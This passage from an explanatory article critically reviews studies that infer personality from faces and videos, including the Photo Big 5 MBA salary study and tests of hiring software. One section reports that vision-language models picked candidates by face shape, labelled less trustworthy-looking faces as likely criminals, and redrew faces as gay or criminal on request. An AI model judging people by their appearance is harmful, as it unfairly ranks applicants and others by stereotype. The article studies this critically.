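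All eight were for agreeableness, and seven involved the sideways movement of neighboring points along the jaw. Those points move together, for example when someone turns their head, so the eight results probably amount to one. With 82 people, any correlation beyond about 0.22 in either direction counts as significant, and these ran from -0.22 to -0.25. Cai and Liu suggest that agreeable people are calmer and therefore move their faces less. That could be true, but a chance result on another part of the face, such as the forehead, would be just as easy to explain.

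They then calculated 4,200 measurements per person, condensed these to 25 or 30 numbers, and trained five kinds of model. Predictions from the best, an algorithm called CatBoost, had correlations of 0.37 to 0.43 with questionnaire scores. These correlations would be remarkable if they held up, since they are about four times the average for Hickman's software, which used face, voice and words from hundreds of people.

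There are several reasons to doubt these results. Even if the researchers had tested only one model, a correlation of 0.40 in 82 people would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.20 to 0.57. They compared ten combinations of model and settings on the same 82 people and highlighted the best, which pushes the figure up, though probably not enough to turn pure noise into 0.40 for all five traits. They also don't say how they chose the models' other settings, or whether they condensed the measurements before or after setting aside the test people. Doing it before would let some information from the test people into training.

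Hickman's results show that such figures can be unstable even in larger groups. The models trained on questionnaires reached 0.30 for extraversion in one group of students, which would look promising on its own, but only 0.01 in the other.

Cai and Liu also report reliability of 0.76 to 0.96, but they trained one model on the odd-numbered frames of each video and another on the even-numbered frames. At 25 frames a second, neighbouring frames are a twenty-fifth of a second apart, and the face hardly moves between them. The reliability is high because the two models saw nearly the same video. Testing whether a person would get the same score a week later would require filming them again.

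### Grades and test scores

A software score could still be useful if it predicted something that questionnaires miss. Hickman and colleagues tested whether the models trained on raters' scores predicted the grades and admissions test scores that students reported. In the larger student group, self-reported personality and raters' scores together explained 12% of the variance in high school grades, and adding the software's scores raised this to 14% or 15%. For the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college admissions test, the figure rose from 18% to 24% or 25%.

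Five extra predictors would add more than one percentage point by chance alone in a group of this size, so the gain for grades is slight. The gain for mathematics looks real, but it was smaller and at best borderline in the other student group. The software did not reliably improve the prediction of college grades in either group.

It is also unclear whether personality explains the gain. Students with higher predicted agreeableness had lower mathematics scores, and the software judged agreeableness largely from words such as "help" and "love". Students who study different subjects probably tell different kinds of stories, so the software may have picked up their interests or schooling. The study did not measure job performance, and Hickman and colleagues say evidence about job performance is necessary before employers can justify using these scores to select staff.

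### A shy person who performs well

Suppose Maya is shy. She avoids parties and rarely speaks in meetings, and she says so on a questionnaire. But she has rehearsed her interview answers, and for two minutes she talks quickly and loudly and smiles at the right moments.

If the software is meant to predict apparent personality, it should give Maya a high extraversion score, because strangers watching the clip would think she is outgoing. A low score would be a mistake, even though it would describe her life better. If she records the answer again after a bad night's sleep and mumbles through it, her score should fall.

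Software meant to predict self-reported personality should give Maya the same low score both times. But her loudness, speaking speed, smiles and word count all suggest extraversion, and they are the cues that predicted raters' impressions in all three of Hickman's groups. Unless the recording contains some other sign of her introversion, no software could tell her from a real extravert. The best it could do is keep its estimates close to the average. With a correlation of 0.07, someone whose behavior looks two standard deviations more extraverted than average should get an estimate only 0.14 standard deviations above average.

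Her words could change this. If asked how she behaves when she joins a new team, Maya might say, fluently and with a smile, that she keeps quiet for the first few weeks. Software that uses the transcript could then predict her questionnaire score quite well. Raters trained to judge what she says might also mark her low, while strangers responding mainly to her manner might mark her high.

An employer would have to decide which of these scores matters for the job. Maya's performance is good evidence if the job consists of short, rehearsed presentations to new clients. If the job depends on speaking up in meetings every day, her questionnaire answer or a former colleague's description of her is probably a better guide.

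## What the software responds to: face shape, expression, grooming or the picture

The network that Kachur and colleagues trained could have predicted conscientiousness from jaw shape, a tidy haircut, a well-lit room or wrinkles that indicate age. These explanations differ in how much the network's prediction should change between pictures of the same person.

### Four possible sources

Face shape means the bones and proportions that change little during adulthood. Habitual expression is the look a face tends to fall into, such as a slight frown in someone who worries a lot. Self-presentation covers people's choices, including glasses, a beard, the angle of the head and which photo to upload. The remaining possibilities are confounds, which can come from the picture (lighting, camera, background) or from the person's demographic group (age, ethnicity).

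Suppose Lena, who wears glasses, gets a score for one photograph and then sends in another. The table shows whether her score should change.

| The software responds to | Lena smiles or tilts her head | Lena takes off her glasses | Lena uses another camera or room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face shape | No | No | No |
| Habitual expression | Yes | No | No |
| Self-presentation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the room was her choice |
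| Properties of the picture | No | No | Yes |
| Age or ethnicity | No | No | No |

A person's face shape and demographic group stay the same from picture to picture, so comparing pictures of one person can't show which of the two the software responds to. Researchers have to compare different people of the same age and ethnicity. Kachur's study used separate models for men and women, so sex can't explain its correlations, but the participants ranged from 18 to 60, and the published correlations don't adjust for age.

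Age could matter a good deal, because people tend to rate themselves as more conscientious as they get older. Suppose conscientiousness correlates with age at 0.2 and a network's estimate of age from a face correlates with real age at 0.9. A score based only on the estimated age would then correlate with conscientiousness at about 0.18, without detecting any other sign of personality. That is half the 0.36 that Kachur's network reached for men.

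The camera also affects what looks like face shape. A phone held 30 centimeters from the tip of the nose is about 40 centimeters from the ears, so the nose looks a third larger, relative to the ears, than it would from far away. At a meter and a half, the difference is 7%. Turning the head also changes the face's apparent proportions. A flat mask turned 30 degrees looks 13% narrower, and Kachur and colleagues accepted pictures with the head turned by up to 30 degrees. A real head is rounder, so the effect is smaller, but software that measures proportions will still pick up some differences in how people hold their phones.

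### Why stable scores don't identify the source

One person's photographs usually share age, hairstyle, lighting and camera angle as well as face shape, so any of these could help explain the consistency of Kachur's predicted scores, in which 79% to 88% of the variance lay between people.

The images included video frames as well as photographs. If a volunteer supplied several frames from one video, the frames would have been almost identical, so their scores would agree whatever the network was responding to. It would be a better test to photograph each person months apart, with different cameras, and have someone else choose the pose and clothes.

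The scores are less stable than the percentages suggest. If 17% of the variance lies between pictures of the same person, the typical gap between the scores of two such pictures is about 41% (the square root of 0.17) of the gap between pictures of two random people.

As precautions, Kachur and colleagues converted the pictures to grayscale, cropped them to the face and lined up the eyes, which removed color and most of the background. They also screened out emotional faces, but dropped only pictures that scored below 0.5 for neutrality on a scale from 0 to 1, so a faint smile could still pass. They accept that makeup, head angle and slight expressions remained in the pictures, and that the effects of these are "inseparable from those of static facial features".

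Conscientious people may also have followed the researchers' instructions about pose, light and makeup more carefully. A network could then find real evidence of conscientiousness in the picture but not in the face, and that evidence would disappear if someone else took the picture. This is a guess, but it would help explain why the network predicted conscientiousness better than the other traits.

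### The same person in a different picture

In 2021, journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting tested a product from the Munich start-up Retorio that scores job applicants' videos on the Big Five. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that a white actress scored lower on conscientiousness when she wore glasses and much lower on neuroticism when she wore a headscarf. Changing her clothes and hair also gave very different results. When the journalists darkened a video of a Black woman, her agreeableness score fell and her neuroticism score rose.

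They also placed an Asian test subject in front of different backgrounds. With a bookshelf or art behind him, the software rated him much more conscientious and much less neurotic than in front of a plain wall. Changing the sound had little effect, although it was supposed to contribute to the assessment.

The changes to background and brightness are the most informative part of this test. The actress presumably had to record a new video for each outfit, so small differences in her performance could explain some of the changes in her scores. But a darker version of the same video shows the same face and the same performance, so its score would have stayed the same if the product had responded only to face shape or expression.

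Retorio replied that, as in a normal job interview, "these factors are taken into account for the assessment". That is a fair defense if the product is meant to predict apparent personality, since a human interviewer might well think that someone in front of a bookshelf looks organized, but a poor one if the employer takes the score as a description of the applicant's actual personality, which a bookshelf doesn't change. It also doesn't cover the darkened video, because applicants don't choose a dim webcam to make an impression.

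The test covered only a few people and the 2021 version of one company's product. It shows that changes unrelated to personality could move the scores, but not how much such factors contributed to score differences between real applicants.

The University of Cambridge's *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous, researchers argue* describes the "Personality Machine", an online tool that researchers and computer science undergraduates modeled on hiring products. Changing the expression, clothing, lighting or background can give "radically different personality readings". Because critics built the tool to demonstrate this weakness, it is weaker evidence about commercial software than a test of an actual product.

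Systems differ in how easily the picture affects them. Pérez Principi and colleagues gave their network the whole frame, including the body and the room, because earlier work had found useful information there. They also cite Ventura and colleagues, who looked inside networks trained on strangers' impressions and found that they relied mainly on the speaker's mouth, eyes, eyebrows and nose.

A network's training before it sees any personality data also matters. The Calipers' *Deep Physiognomy* summarizes an experiment in which Keles and colleagues (2021) altered the colors of face images, removed the hair or changed the brightness, and tested how well networks still predicted people's judgments of the faces. Accuracy fell by 0.28 on average for networks first trained to recognize objects, but by only 0.05 for those first trained to identify faces.

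Kachur's system starts with a network trained to tell faces apart, so lighting and hair probably affect it less than they affect many other systems. But this training makes the network retain whatever stays the same across photographs of a person. That includes age and ethnicity as well as face shape, so the training does not protect against confounding by age or ethnicity.

The worst failures occur when the groups compared come from different collections of pictures. An article from McGill University describes a study whose "normal" examples were studio photographs of models and whose "drug addict" examples were police mugshots. Software can separate those two sets by their lighting without learning anything about drug use. The same article says that the software in another paper, since retracted for lack of ethics approval, detected criminality only when the criminals and non-criminals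 were photographed in different circumstances. Bowyer, King and colleagues, in *The “Criminality from Face” Illusion*, argue that all attempts to detect criminality from faces are bound to fail.

Personality studies rarely have such a crude flaw, because all the volunteers usually upload pictures to the same website. A weaker form of the problem can still arise if, for example, extraverts take more of their pictures outdoors. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* notes that these algorithms can detect subtle but systematic differences between sets of images.

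### Why face shape might be linked to personality

Lighting and grooming can affect scores without fully explaining them. Kachur and colleagues give four reasons to expect that some of the information comes from the face itself.

Genes are the first possible link between face shape and personality. They influence the shape of the face and account for roughly 30% to 60% of the differences between people in the Big Five, but this doesn't show that the same genes are involved in both. Height and blood group are both inherited, yet you can't work out someone's blood group from their height. The theory needs genes that affect both face and personality, whereas the studies cited in its support look at one or the other. One of the face studies concerns fetal alcohol spectrum disorders, which result from drinking during pregnancy rather than from inherited genes. These disorders show how a single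 cause can affect both face and behavior, but they provide little evidence about most people.

Hormones could also influence both face shape and personality. Testosterone affects skull growth, and some research links it to competitiveness and dominance, at least in men. If it were the main explanation, personality should be easier to predict from men's faces than from women's, and the traits closest to dominance and aggression should be the easiest to predict. But the network predicted most traits better for women, and it predicted conscientiousness best for both sexes.

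Personality might also adapt to how other people respond to someone's face. If strangers trust someone with a kind-looking face, that person may find it easier to be kind, and someone who meets constant suspicion may become hostile. Kachur and colleagues cite long-term studies that found both this effect and its opposite, in which people develop against the expectations their appearance creates. If people mostly became what their faces suggest, strangers' impressions should match self-descriptions fairly well, but most studies using neutral photographs found a weak match or none. The two effects could be canceling each other out, but then a face wouldn't help predict anyone's personality.

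The remaining idea is that decades of smiling or scowling may leave marks in a person's wrinkles and muscles. If so, older faces should be more informative than young ones, which researchers could check in any large collection of pictures with a wide range of ages. Extraversion and neuroticism should also be the easiest traits to predict, because they are the most closely tied to emotion. In Kachur's study they were not, and the researchers suggest that this is because they selected neutral pictures. But a permanent mark should still be visible in a neutral picture, so their suggestion makes more sense if a passing smile is what usually reveals these traits.

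These arguments do not rule out a small effect of face shape, but they make it hard to attribute the network's particular pattern of results to face shape.

### The case of wide faces

The most studied claim about face shape concerns the facial width-to-height ratio, which is the width between the cheekbones divided by the height from the brow to the upper lip. Researchers like the measure because it takes a few seconds to calculate, is reliable and works on people with beards.

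Kachur and colleagues list early studies that linked a higher facial width-to-height ratio to aggression in hockey players, achievement drive in US presidents, deception, dominance and risk-taking. Other studies reported that men with wider faces had more testosterone, which seemed to explain these links. In 2015 Haselhuhn, Ormiston and Wong concluded from a meta-analysis that the ratio predicts aggression in men.

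One of the positive studies fits poorly with the hormone explanation. In 2014, Lefevre and colleagues found that the ratio predicted how dominant and aggressive people said they were, in both men and women, while a measure of how masculine the face looked did not. If testosterone were shaping both face and temperament, the masculinity measure should have predicted those self-ratings too.

Small studies can also make a weak or nonexistent effect look substantial. With 40 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.31 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. If journals mostly publish significant results, published small studies will mostly report correlations at least that large, even if the true value is 0.05. A meta-analysis of published studies will also overstate the effect unless it corrects for the unpublished ones. With 10,000 people the threshold drops to 0.02, so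 a large study that finds nothing is much more informative than a small one.

Kosinski's large 2017 study gives its result in the title, *Facial Width-to-Height Ratio Does Not Predict Self-Reported Behavioral Tendencies*. This doesn't directly contradict the meta-analysis, because wide-faced men could conceivably be a little more aggressive, on the ice for example, without describing themselves that way on a questionnaire. But the software learns from questionnaire answers, so the null result is the relevant one.

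Kachur and colleagues mention only the positive findings when they discuss the ratio. They cite Kosinski's paper later, to support the remark that results on faces and personality are inconsistent and "hardly replicable".

They reply that looking at single features was always the wrong approach, and that a network can find information in the face as a whole. This is mathematically possible. If 36 unrelated features each correlated with a trait at only 0.04, too weak for most studies to detect, the best combination of them would correlate with it at 0.24, because the shares of variance add up (36 × 0.04² = 0.24²). That is the network's average correlation. However, the calculation would be the same if the 36 features were small differences in lighting, hair, head angle and makeup.

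### AI models that judge faces by their shape

Software can respond strongly to face shape even if the shape carries almost no information about the person. The clearest evidence comes from vision-language models, the kind of general-purpose system that Kang and colleagues tested on First Impressions.

*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) reports 13 experiments on four such models. The experiments used computer-generated faces from earlier research, in which psychologists had collected ratings of many faces, worked out which features of shape and texture made people look competent or trustworthy, and adjusted each face to have more or less of those features. Two versions of one face could therefore differ in how competent they looked while the rest of the picture stayed the same.

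On each trial the model saw two versions and had to say which person was more competent, or more trustworthy. The people are not real, so there is no correct answer, and the study measured how often the model chose the face that humans tend to favor. The model also had to choose whom to hire as a university president, whose start-up to invest in and who should manage a retirement fund. The table shows the results for faces that varied in apparent competence, where guessing would give 50%.

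| Model | Judged more competent (or less incompetent) | Chosen for the job, investment or fund |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 89.4% |

The newer models relied on the face at least as much as GPT-4o did. The difference was largest for pairs of very similar faces. When asked whom to hire or fund, GPT-5 chose the more competent-looking face in these pairs 91.1% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 48.3% of the time, roughly chance.

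GPT-4o also tended to pick the expected face when asked about traits that overlap with the Big Five. It did so in about three-quarters of trials both for hardworking, lazy and careless, which overlap with conscientiousness, and for warm and selfish, which overlap with agreeableness. When asked which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, a human trafficker or a fraudster, it chose the less trustworthy-looking face 68.7% of the time. The researchers had first dropped the questions GPT-4o refused to answer, so this figure doesn't measure how willing it was to accuse people in general.

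In another experiment, GPT-4o judged photographs of rhesus macaques that people had previously rated as nice or mean, and picked the nicer-looking monkey as more trustworthy 66% of the time. Lehr and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned something general about faces and was not repeating ratings from its training data. But they used only ten monkeys, so a few chance features could have strongly influenced the result.

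Lehr and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4o is more biased than people. They estimate that humans making the same choices about competence would pick the expected face 62.7% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the model. Part of this difference must arise because people have somewhat different tastes in faces, whereas one model gives similar answers when asked repeatedly. Lehr and colleagues treat the numbers as a demonstration, not a precise comparison. Still, an employer who replaced twenty interviewers with one model would apply a single set of prejudices to every applicant, whereas some of the interviewers' prejudices would have cancelled out.

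In *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality*, a report on the study for the news site PsyPost, Dolan (2026) wrote that facial structure "provides no real information" about a person's traits. This is slightly too strong, since the meta-analysis of trustworthiness impressions found a weak link. Lehr and colleagues more carefully say that such judgments have little to no basis in reality.

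Attractiveness has a similar effect on these models. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues tested seven open-source models on pictures of 462 people, each with and without a beauty filter. On average, attractiveness changed the models' decisions in 86.2% of the 91 scenarios, and the models tended to attribute traits such as trustworthiness and confidence to attractive people. Because a filter changes the picture but not the person, a trait score that changes with the filter must partly measure the picture.

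The models do refuse some judgments about faces. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) tested image models from Google and OpenAI. Both consistently declined to say whether the person in a single photograph was gay or straight, and they declined more than 90% of the time when asked which of two photographed people was more likely to be gay. But when asked to redraw a face so that it looked gay or straight, Google's model almost always complied and OpenAI's usually did. Both also complied with more than 97% of requests to redraw someone as having, or not having, a criminal record.

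A separate program could tell the redrawn "gay" faces from the "straight" ones 83% to 88% of the time, compared with about 50% for two batches made with the same instruction. Datta and colleagues then estimated how much the program relied on each part of the image. For women's faces, hair accounted for nearly half and skin about 35%, while the nose accounted for less than 2% and the eyes less than 1%. Hair and skin fill much of any portrait, which raises their share. But the stereotype in these pictures seems to consist largely of hairstyle and complexion, which people can change with a haircut or makeup, and hardly at all of the bone structure that physiognomists claimed to read.

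## Career outcomes as evidence: the Photo Big 5 study

A score has predictive usefulness to the degree that it improves forecasts of something people care about. It can do so without construct validity, and even when nobody knows what in the picture produced it. For example, a program that estimated the price of the watch in each profile picture would probably forecast salaries fairly well. Labeling its output "conscientiousness" would leave the forecasts just as good, but the output would still be an estimate of watch prices.

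In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), Marius Guenzel and Shimon Kogan, who teach finance at the Wharton School, Marina Niessner of Indiana University and Kelly Shue of Yale tested whether face scores predict careers. They scored the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 MBA graduates with an updated version of the network that Kachur and colleagues had trained on questionnaire answers, and called the results the "Photo Big 5". Some combinations of scores were associated with better-ranked business schools, higher pay and longer stays in the first job. The team presents this as evidence that non-cognitive skills play a critical role in careers. That conclusion requires construct validity, meaning that the scores must measure the graduates' personalities.

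The figures below on pay, tenure and school ranking come from the March 2025 version of the study. A revised version, published through the National Bureau of Economic Research (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2026), adds results on how well people's scores match their jobs.

### From a profile picture to a salary

Revelio Labs, a company that collects LinkedIn profiles, supplied the career histories and pictures. Guenzel and colleagues started with 235,930 people who had finished a full-time MBA at one of 110 leading US schools between 2000 and 2023 and started a job by the following year. About 62% had a profile picture, and the scoring software rejected a quarter of those for reasons such as a badly positioned or unevenly lit face. After the team dropped people whose first job was outside the US, 70,593 men and 26,316 women remained. The team analyzed men and women separately because Kachur's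 group had trained a separate network for each.

The updated network was trained on data from 128,453 people, about ten times as many as in the original study. However, the accuracy figures Guenzel and colleagues quote are for the original network.

LinkedIn profiles don't list salaries, so Revelio Labs estimated them with a statistical model based on job title, company, location, experience and seniority, using sources such as visa applications and job advertisements. Estimated first pay after the MBA averaged $155,388 for men and $137,507 for women.

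### What makes a score "desirable"

For each sex, the team used regression to find the weights on the five scores that best fit starting pay. They then applied those weights to predict everyone's pay, and compared the average prediction in the top fifth with that in the bottom fifth. A "desirable" personality is therefore whatever mix of scores went with higher pay in this sample.

The table shows the percent change in first pay when a score rose by one standard deviation. One set of results adjusts only for graduation year. The other also adjusts for race, age, attractiveness, business school and properties of the photo, such as blur, glasses and facial expression.

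| Score | Men, year only | Men, all controls | Women, year only | Women, all controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +2.5 | +0.5 | -1.6 | -0.6 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.5 | +0.4 | +3.0 | +0.9 |
| Extraversion | +0.4 | +1.7 | -1.0 | +1.4 |
| Neuroticism | -0.4 | +0.4 | -2.3 | -0.6 |
| Openness | -1.4 | -0.6 | -0.3 | +0.4 |
| Top fifth compared with bottom fifth | 8.4 | 4.3 | 11.8 | 4.7 |

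The most desirable face depends on the controls, the outcome, and the person's sex. Before controls were added, men did best if the software scored them as agreeable, and women did slightly better if it scored them as introverted. With controls, extraversion was the strongest predictor for both. Higher extraversion scores went with higher pay but lower-ranked schools, and higher conscientiousness scores went with faster pay growth for men but slower growth for women. These reversals don't prove that the scores are wrong, since real traits can help in one setting and hurt in another, but they mean that "desirable" has no fixed meaning across the results.

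Because the weights are fitted to the outcome, the method finds a desirable combination even in meaningless numbers. By a rough calculation, giving each graduate five random scores would produce a gap between the top and bottom fifths of about 1% for men and 2% for women. That is too small to explain the gaps in first pay, but it is a bigger problem for some of the other results. The team reports that pay grew 2.4% more over the first five years for women with desirable scores than for other women. Judging from the paper's standard errors, random scores would produce a difference of about the same size.

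### How much the scores explain

Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the variation in careers remains unexplained. Even with all five scores and all the controls, the regressions explain about 20% of the variation in men's first pay and 26% in women's. The gaps of 8.4% and 11.8% imply that the scores alone explain roughly 0.3% of the variation among men and 0.7% among women. Using them to guess which of two random graduates of the same sex earns more would give the right answer 52% to 53% of the time. After the controls, the scores' share falls to about 0.1% for both sexes.

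A gap of 4.3% is still worth almost $7,000 a year to the average man in the sample. The team argues that this is comparable to other differences that people take seriously, such as the pay gap between Black and white graduates, which was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women with the same controls. That comparison depends on using the top and bottom fifths, which leaves out the middle 60% of graduates. Comparing the top half with the bottom half would shrink the men's gap to about 2.5%, below the racial gap for men.

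The comparison with attractiveness has a similar flaw because it mixes two scales. Guenzel and colleagues conclude that personality scores matter more by comparing the 4.3% difference between the top and bottom fifths of men with the 1.4% that went with one standard deviation of attractiveness. The top and bottom fifths of a bell curve are on average 2.8 standard deviations apart. Across that gap, the difference for attractiveness is about 3.9% for men, which is nearly as large and comes from a single score instead of five with fitted weights. For women it is about 2%, so the personality scores have a clearer lead there.

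### Did the scores measure the graduates' personalities?

The March 2025 paper never compares the graduates' photo scores with personality questionnaires. Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* makes this one of its main criticisms, and Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, confirms that the MBA sample took no personality assessments. The team relies instead on the accuracy Kachur's group measured in Russian-speaking volunteers with neutral expressions, but American MBA graduates often smile in their LinkedIn pictures.

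A partial exception appears in slides from February 2025, where Guenzel and colleagues compare photo scores with survey answers for 544 men and 380 women, apparently from a smaller sample of students at top business schools. The average correlation was 0.166 for men and 0.186 for women, so the photo scores and the survey shared only about 3% of their variance. These correlations are lower than the 0.24 that Kachur's group reported, as one would expect when software is applied to a new population, but they are still some evidence that the photo scores reflect self-reported personality. If these students were also in the LinkedIn sample, Gizmodo's statement that none of the people pictured took a test is slightly too strong.

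The correlations among the five scores are a further reason for doubt. In Kachur's questionnaires, agreeable men also tended to be conscientious, with a correlation of 0.41. Among male MBA graduates, the photo scores for the same two traits correlate at -0.30. Conscientiousness, extraversion and openness, which are supposed to be separate traits, correlate at 0.64 to 0.74 in the men's photo scores. Even if business schools select unusual people, it is hard to see how that could produce such a different pattern. A simpler explanation is that the software responds to a few visible features and counts them toward several traits.

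### Estimated pay and late photographs

Gizmodo also objects that the pay figures are estimates. Revelio Labs gives about the same figure to two people with the same title, employer, city and experience, even if one negotiated a much larger bonus. The study therefore shows which kinds of jobs people listed on LinkedIn, but little about who earned more than their colleagues. When the team repeated the analysis within 376 occupations, the gap fell from 4.3% to 2.8% for men and from 4.7% to 4.2% for women. The remaining gap must come mostly from differences in employer, location and seniority.

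The tenure results, which are the largest in the paper, avoid this problem because people list their start and end dates. Among graduates, men in the top fifth for "desirable" scores stayed in their first job 20% longer than men in the bottom fifth, and the difference for women was 37%. But someone who stops updating their profile appears never to have left their job, and their photo is also old. The team adjusts for how old people look in their photos, which should remove part of this effect.

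The timing of the photographs weakens the study's claims to predict career outcomes. Graduates in the sample finished their degrees as early as 2000, but the team collected the data in 2023. Men were on average 30 when they finished the MBA and looked 34 in their pictures. So in many cases the photograph came after the job whose pay it is supposed to predict. A well-paid consultant can afford a professional photographer, and some employers arrange portraits for their staff, so the salary could be affecting the picture.

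### Employers who favor certain faces

Volunteers who describe themselves as extraverted might have slightly more open expressions, even when they try to look neutral. The network would then learn to give such faces higher extraversion scores. If recruiters also prefer open expressions, they would offer those people better jobs, and the scores would correlate with higher pay even if extraversion itself doesn't help at work and the recruiters never find out who is extraverted.

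This explanation doesn't require recruiters to be unusually prejudiced, since an effect of a few percent would be enough. Guenzel and colleagues adjust for estimated attractiveness, but a face can look competent without being beautiful. They regard how others perceive someone's personality as a separate question that their paper doesn't address, so the main rival explanation remains untested.

Hiring by the scores could improve performance if they pick up traits that make people better at their work, but if they pick up what other employers like in a face, it would copy those employers' taste without improving the work. Pay data can't show which explanation is right, because pay partly reflects what employers believe about someone.

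### What the controls remove

Guenzel and colleagues reply to such concerns with their long list of controls, which rule out some simple explanations, such as that high earners just have sharper pictures. But the association shrank considerably as controls were added. For men, the gap between the top and bottom fifths was 10.9% after adjusting for graduation year and race. Adding attractiveness and the properties of the picture cut it to 4.6%, so more than half of the association overlapped with things like apparent age, expression and glasses. For women, the same step reduced the gap from 11.5% to 8.6%, and adjusting for age and school brought it down to 4.7%.

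Software also estimated most of the controls, and an imprecise control removes only part of a confound. When the researchers checked their race classifications against students' own answers, the correlation was 0.77 for being Black and 0.51 for being Hispanic. At 0.77, about 40% of any confounding by that characteristic can remain after adjustment, and at 0.51 about three-quarters can. The attractiveness score presumably has the same weakness.

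The team also tested whether the scores reflected academic ability. Among 1,374 students at several top business schools, photo scores were only weakly correlated with grades and admissions test results. The correlations averaged 0.06 for men and 0.09 for women. Adding grades and test results to the regression left the pay gaps unchanged, at 22% for men and about 16% for women, so academic ability is unlikely to explain them. But the gaps come from only 883 men and 217 women with pay data. In a group of 217, five random scores would produce a gap of close to 20%, so the women's figure is not evidence of a link between photo scores and pay.

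### Eight years between pictures

For 273 of those students, the researchers had both a LinkedIn picture and one from the school's photo directory, taken on average eight years earlier. When they fitted a line relating the two sets of scores for each trait, a directory score one point higher went with a LinkedIn score 0.57 points higher for openness and 0.69 for conscientiousness, with the other traits in between. Many of the directory pictures were black and white, so this is good evidence that the scores don't depend mainly on color, lighting or how someone's hair was cut that day.

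They also report that the slopes rose to between 0.93 and 0.96 when they forced the lines through zero, and they treat this as further support. It isn't support, because two unrelated sets of scores with the same average (about 0.5) and standard deviation (about 0.12) would give a slope of about 0.95. A line from zero to the middle of the cloud of points has a slope close to 1 wherever the individual points lie.

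Another test, in the appendix, used laboratory photographs of 65 people with neutral and happy expressions. The scores varied less than a third as much between photographs of the same person as between people. Like the eight-year comparison, this shows that the software responds to something fairly lasting about a person's appearance, which could just as well be a look that recruiters like as a sign of personality.

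### Agreement with questionnaire studies

The Photo Big 5 study's best argument is that its photo scores relate to careers in some of the same ways as questionnaire scores do. Among both men and women, higher conscientiousness and lower extraversion scores were associated with attending better-ranked schools. Earlier studies found that those traits relate to college performance and standardized test scores in the same directions. If the photo scores only reflected which faces people like, this pattern would have no obvious explanation. One weakness is that men's conscientiousness and extraversion scores correlate at 0.70. When two scores are that strongly correlated, a regression can give them opposite signs on weak evidence.

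The match is weaker for pay. Guenzel and colleagues compare the men's results with a 1991 meta-analysis of job performance, in which conscientiousness and extraversion were also the most helpful traits. But job performance is different from pay, and the men's pattern appears only after adjusting for the picture and age. Without those adjustments, agreeableness was the strongest predictor and extraversion hardly mattered.

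Flinn, Todd and Zhang's *Labor Market Returns to Personality* (2025) is a closer comparison because they studied wages, using a German survey that follows people over time. They linked better outcomes to higher conscientiousness, higher emotional stability and lower agreeableness. The female graduates' photo scores fit all three patterns, but the men's fit none of them clearly. Men who looked more agreeable or more neurotic earned slightly more, and conscientiousness had no reliable effect on men's pay after adjusting for school.

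### Matching people to jobs

The 2026 version reports that people tend to enter occupations that value the personality traits inferred from their photos, and that they earn more when those inferred traits suit the job. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers linked job descriptions to personality traits and found this pay difference among people in the same occupation category.

Research without photographs has found something similar. *Personality Match Between Employee and Job Linked with Higher Income*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study by Denissen and colleagues in which people whose traits were closer to the ideal for their job tended to earn more. The sample was 8,458 full-time workers, according to Frantz's *Your job matches your personality*. The workers' traits came from Big Five data, not from their faces, so the study's agreement with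 the 2026 result counts in favor of the photo scores.

The matching result is harder to explain by a general preference for attractive faces, which would help people in every occupation. It could still arise if employers wanted faces that look right for the job, such as a friendly-looking salesperson or a serious-looking accountant. People also choose pictures that suit the job they already have. Someone in sales has good reason to upload a warm, smiling portrait, and if the software scores such portraits as more extraverted, salespeople will seem well matched to sales.

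### How others received the study

Marginal Revolution's *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), a post on an economics blog, reviewed the paper favorably but accepted that, because the scores come from machine learning, it isn't possible to say in simple terms what the five traits are. That position is reasonable for someone who only wants a forecast, but awkward for a paper that draws conclusions about personality.

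Doctorow (2025), in *Business school professors trained an AI to judge workers' personalities*, labeled the study "digital phrenology", and Gizmodo also compared it to phrenology. The post's title is slightly wrong, because the professors used a network that Kachur's group had already trained.

The team has also changed how it presents the work. An earlier abstract, *AI Prediction of Labor Outcomes*, described the scores as readily available to all employers and suited to wide use in hiring and promotion. In the 2025 paper, the team says it does not advocate using the scores to screen applicants, partly because people can't easily change their faces.

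### Data that could separate the explanations

We can't tell from the size of the effect whether personality explains it. Suppose questionnaire scores for all five traits together correlate with pay at 0.2, and photo scores correlate with questionnaire scores at 0.2. If personality were the only link between photo scores and pay, they would correlate at 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The gaps in the March 2025 paper imply a correlation of about 0.03 after the controls. That is close to what the team's explanation would predict, but a mild preference among recruiters for certain faces could easily produce an effect of the same size.

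A better test would measure the graduates' personalities with a questionnaire and descriptions from colleagues. If the photo scores are linked to pay through personality, most of the link should disappear among people with the same questionnaire scores and descriptions. If the link remains, the software is picking up something else. Detecting a correlation of 0.04 reliably takes about 5,000 people, so the 924 students who answered the survey are too few.

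Researchers could test whether employers' reactions to faces explain the link between photo scores and pay by asking experienced recruiters to rate the same photographs for competence and likability. If the photo scores didn't improve a forecast of pay that already included those ratings, employers' reactions would be the likelier explanation. Researchers could also study employers that hire without seeing candidates, for example through anonymous written tests, because a preference for certain faces can't influence who gets those jobs.

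The photographs should come from before the job search, as the school directories' pictures do, and the salaries from payroll or tax records. The team could test the weights without new data by fitting them to graduates from 2000 to 2015 and checking whether the same "desirable" scores go with higher pay in later classes. For an employer, the most useful outcome would be a direct measure of work, such as sales or error rates, taken by someone who has never seen the employee's face.

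## The charge of physiognomy and pseudoscience

Critics who call face scoring "physiognomy" make a scientific complaint, that developers treat appearance as evidence of character without good grounds, and a moral one, that people have long used such readings to rank and persecute others. The charge fits some research on faces and video much better than other research.

### What physiognomists believed

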